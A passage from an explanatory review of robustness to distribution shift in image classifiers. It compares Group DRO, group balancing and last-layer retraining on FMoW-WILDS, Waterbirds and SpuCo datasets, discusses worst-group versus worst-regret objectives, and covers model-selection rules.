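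Changing the network's settings, the length of training or the amount of training data only moved models along the line. Fine-tuning from ImageNet improved both scores, but the models stayed on the same line. Izmailov and colleagues found a similar pattern on FMoW without rescaling, where each extra point of average accuracy went with about 1.1 extra points in the worst region.

The paper explains the pattern with a two-class model. The embeddings of each class form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

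$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 84% accuracy falls to 76% and one with 98% falls to 92%. The random movement hardly matters, because in many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses.

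That last step fails if the model has learned from data that contain information about the shift. Such a model can end up above the line. This may explain why the CLIP model in Li and colleagues' comparison did better on later African images than three models with similar accuracy on older ones. CLIP's pretraining data could have included images of more recent or more varied buildings.

The line is useful for checking claims of improvement. Suppose a new method raises average accuracy and worst-region accuracy by four points each. An ordinary model with the same average would have gained about as much in the worst region, judging by Izmailov and colleagues' slope. The new model is better, but the method hasn't helped the worst region in particular. Showing that it had would require a comparison with an ordinary model of equal average accuracy.

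### Where training methods help

Results differ on benchmarks with a stronger spurious attribute. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds. In the main comparison, the methods had no attribute labels, so those designed for groups treated each class as a group.

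They then split the network into the part that produces embeddings and the last layer, and balanced the training of one part at a time. For each kind of shift, the table shows the average change in WGA relative to ordinary training across the datasets where that shift dominates.

| Main shift | Balanced training of the embeddings | Balanced training of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
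| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues that, under spurious correlations, the embeddings are good enough and the problem is in the last layer. It doesn't support the same conclusion for the other shifts. In FMoW-WILDS, region mainly shows attribute imbalance and the test years don't appear in the training data, so this evidence suggests that retraining the last layer on balanced data should gain almost nothing. The ten-point gain on FMoW therefore seems even more likely to come from newer images, although Yang and colleagues did not test FMoW.

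NICO++, with 60 classes, is the closest of their datasets to a many-class task. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 35.0% there, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Last-layer retraining scored highest, at 38.0%, but its 3-point gain is smaller than that standard deviation. Group DRO (31.1%) and upweighting (25.0%) scored lower than ordinary training. On Living-17, with 17 classes, the best method gained about five points. Over all 12 datasets, last-layer retraining averaged 66.2% and ordinary training 59.9%. That average gain is about twice the gain on NICO++, so it is a poor forecast for a task with many classes.

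Yang and colleagues found that models with higher WGA also tended to have lower precision on their worst class, a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. A model that predicts "school" more readily will find more of the schools in a neglected group, but more of its "school" predictions will be wrong. Someone using the predictions to map schools would want to know both the WGA and the precision.

### More groups and more classes

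Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, built two datasets with more than two classes. SpuCoAnimals has landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, each with a common and an uncommon background, which makes eight groups. SpuCoSun has four kinds of scene, such as residential and recreational, and an image generator added an object to each image. In training, 98.5% of the images in a class contain the same type of object, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes, and the three other types appear in 0.5% each. This makes 16 groups, 12 of them rare.

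The team trained over 5,000 models. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy weighted by the groups' shares of the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds (4 groups) | UrbanCars (8) | SpuCoAnimals (8) | SpuCoSun (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.1% / 97.8% | 56.8% / 96.4% | 39.0% / 75.8% | 29.3% / 96.0% |
| Group balancing | 88.1% / 95.5% | 82.7% / 92.8% | 69.9% / 79.1% | 69.9% / 79.1% |
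| Group DRO | 85.7% / 94.3% | 78.9% / 92.7% | 67.1% / 75.1% | 65.5% / 78.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.6% / 93.4% | 81.9% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 80.0% | 67.3% / 79.9% |

All three remedies work on every dataset, so training still helps when there are more groups. On SpuCoSun, balancing raised WGA by 40 points but lowered average accuracy by 17, which is a large loss if the group proportions in the training data resemble those the model will meet in use.

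The remaining gap tends to be larger with more groups. Averaged over the eight methods meant to improve the worst group, it is 6.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA, about 13 on each of the two datasets with eight groups, and 15.1 on SpuCoSun. The paper's text describes a steeper rise, from at most 5 points to 18, but its table of scores doesn't support those figures. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, the datasets also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the trend is due to the number of groups.

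Simple balancing beat Group DRO on all four datasets in the table, but Group DRO led by 0.8 points on CelebA, which is not in the table. Joshi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO's constantly changing weights make training harder when there are many groups. At the end of training on SpuCoSun, Group DRO's weights differed widely between rare groups of the same class, even though those groups were the same size. The comparison on SpuCoAnimals is less certain than the others because balancing has the same two scores there as on SpuCoSun, possibly because of a copying error.

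When the groups aren't labelled, some methods infer them from how a first model behaves early in training, when it usually relies on the spurious attribute. This is harder if the attribute takes longer to learn. One version of SpuCoSun uses a single object for each type, such as a golf ball for sports equipment. In the standard version, sports equipment can be a golf ball, a tennis ball or a basketball. Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to the first model's mistakes, had a WGA of 63.5% on the single-object version and 55.8% on the standard one. World regions surely vary more than these objects, but satellite images come with coordinates, so their regions don't have to be inferred.

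Even SpuCoSun has only four classes, and its attribute nearly determines the class. FMoW has up to 310 class-region groups, and region predicts class much less strongly, so neither the 40-point gain nor the size of the gap carries over directly.

### Why minimising the worst loss can fail

**The worst group can change after the training years.** Africa was one of the two regions where Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier did best on images from the training years. Group DRO over regions would therefore tend to give Africa less weight than Europe, unless the margin for small groups reversed the order. The classifier did poorly on Africa only in later images, which the training objective never includes.

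**The model can memorise a small group.** If all 310 class-region groups were sampled with equal probability, the model would see the only image in a one-image group about 12,000 times over 50 passes. The group's training loss would soon be close to zero, so Group DRO would give the group little weight, even though the model might still fail on every new image from it.

**A region's average loss can hide poor performance on its rare classes.** Weighting by region multiplies the weight of every African image by the same factor. If 30% of those images show houses and 1% show airports, a three-point gain on houses raises Africa's accuracy as much as a 90-point gain on airports. Training for the worst region will therefore usually improve houses more than airports. Treating each class-region pair as a group would give airports more weight, but it would bring back the problem of tiny groups and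 train the model for an even class mix that the region doesn't have.

Some errors are unavoidable, because clouds may hide a building or the label may be wrong. Suppose there are two classes and a random 20% of one group's labels are wrong. Even the best possible model would have an expected loss of about 0.50 on that group, while the loss on a group with clean labels can approach zero. Group DRO will keep shifting weight to the noisy group until its loss is no longer the highest. Past a certain point, the extra weight doesn't improve the noisy group and leaves less weight for groups that could still improve.

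A hypothetical example shows how large that cost can be. A model has a setting $t$ between 0 and 1 that favours a hard region at the expense of an easy one. The error rates, in percent, are

$$e_{\text{hard}}=40+9(1-t)^2,\qquad e_{\text{easy}}=2+36t^2.$$

No setting can bring the error below 40% in the hard region or 2% in the easy one. Regret is the difference between a group's error and the lowest error possible for that group. Minimising the worst regret means solving

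$$\min_\theta\max_g\left[L_g(\theta)-L_g^*\right],$$

where $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss any available model can reach on group $g$. In the example, error rates take the place of losses.

| What training minimises | $t$ | Error in hard region | Error in easy region | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the two regions | 0.20 | 45.8% | 3.4% | 5.8 points |
| Worst error | 1.00 | 40.0% | 38.0% | 36.0 points |
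| Worst regret | 0.33 | 44.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 points |

The hard region always has the higher error, so minimising the worst error pushes $t$ to 1. Compared with minimising the worst regret, this lowers error by four points in the hard region but raises it by 32 points in the easy one. It still has the best WGA in the table, 60% against 56%, so it would rank first on a leaderboard that reported only WGA.

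Regret is hard to compute in practice because $L_g^*$ is unknown. The obvious way to estimate it is to train a model on the group alone, but 1,600 African images are too few to train a good classifier for 62 classes. The estimated minimum would be too high, so the regret would look small, and training would give Africa too little weight because its data are scarce. Koh and colleagues mention a related adjustment, called baselining, for online comments, where some groups may be harder to judge than others. It would have the same problem with small groups.

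Africa's low score on FMoW-WILDS is mostly avoidable. The gain from training on newer images shows that at least 16 points of the ordinary classifier's error were avoidable. But that gain required different data, which neither objective can provide by reweighting the old images.

### Choosing among the trained models

The choice of settings can affect WGA more than the choice of method. Joshi and colleagues report that poor settings can lower WGA by more than 70 points, even when they fall within sensible ranges. The usual remedy is to keep the model with the highest WGA on validation images, which requires group labels for those images.

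On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training against an ideal rule that picks the highest test WGA. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, gave a test WGA 1.8 points below the ideal on average. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

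Each of the six datasets has two classes, so the worst class always makes up a large part of the data and often contains the worst group. With 62 classes, the class with the lowest accuracy could be one that the model confuses with another class in every region, in which case its accuracy wouldn't show whether the model does worse in Africa.

FMoW-WILDS has region labels, but choosing a model by worst-region accuracy is also unreliable on it. Of Koh and colleagues' four methods, IRM had the second-highest worst-region accuracy on the later validation set but the lowest on the test set. Accuracy on Africa's 803 validation images has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 0.35 for average accuracy over all 19,915. Since worst-region accuracy closely follows average accuracy on this benchmark, average validation accuracy may be the better guide. On CelebA, however, stopping training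 at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.6 points, so the right rule depends on whether average and worst-group accuracy rise together.
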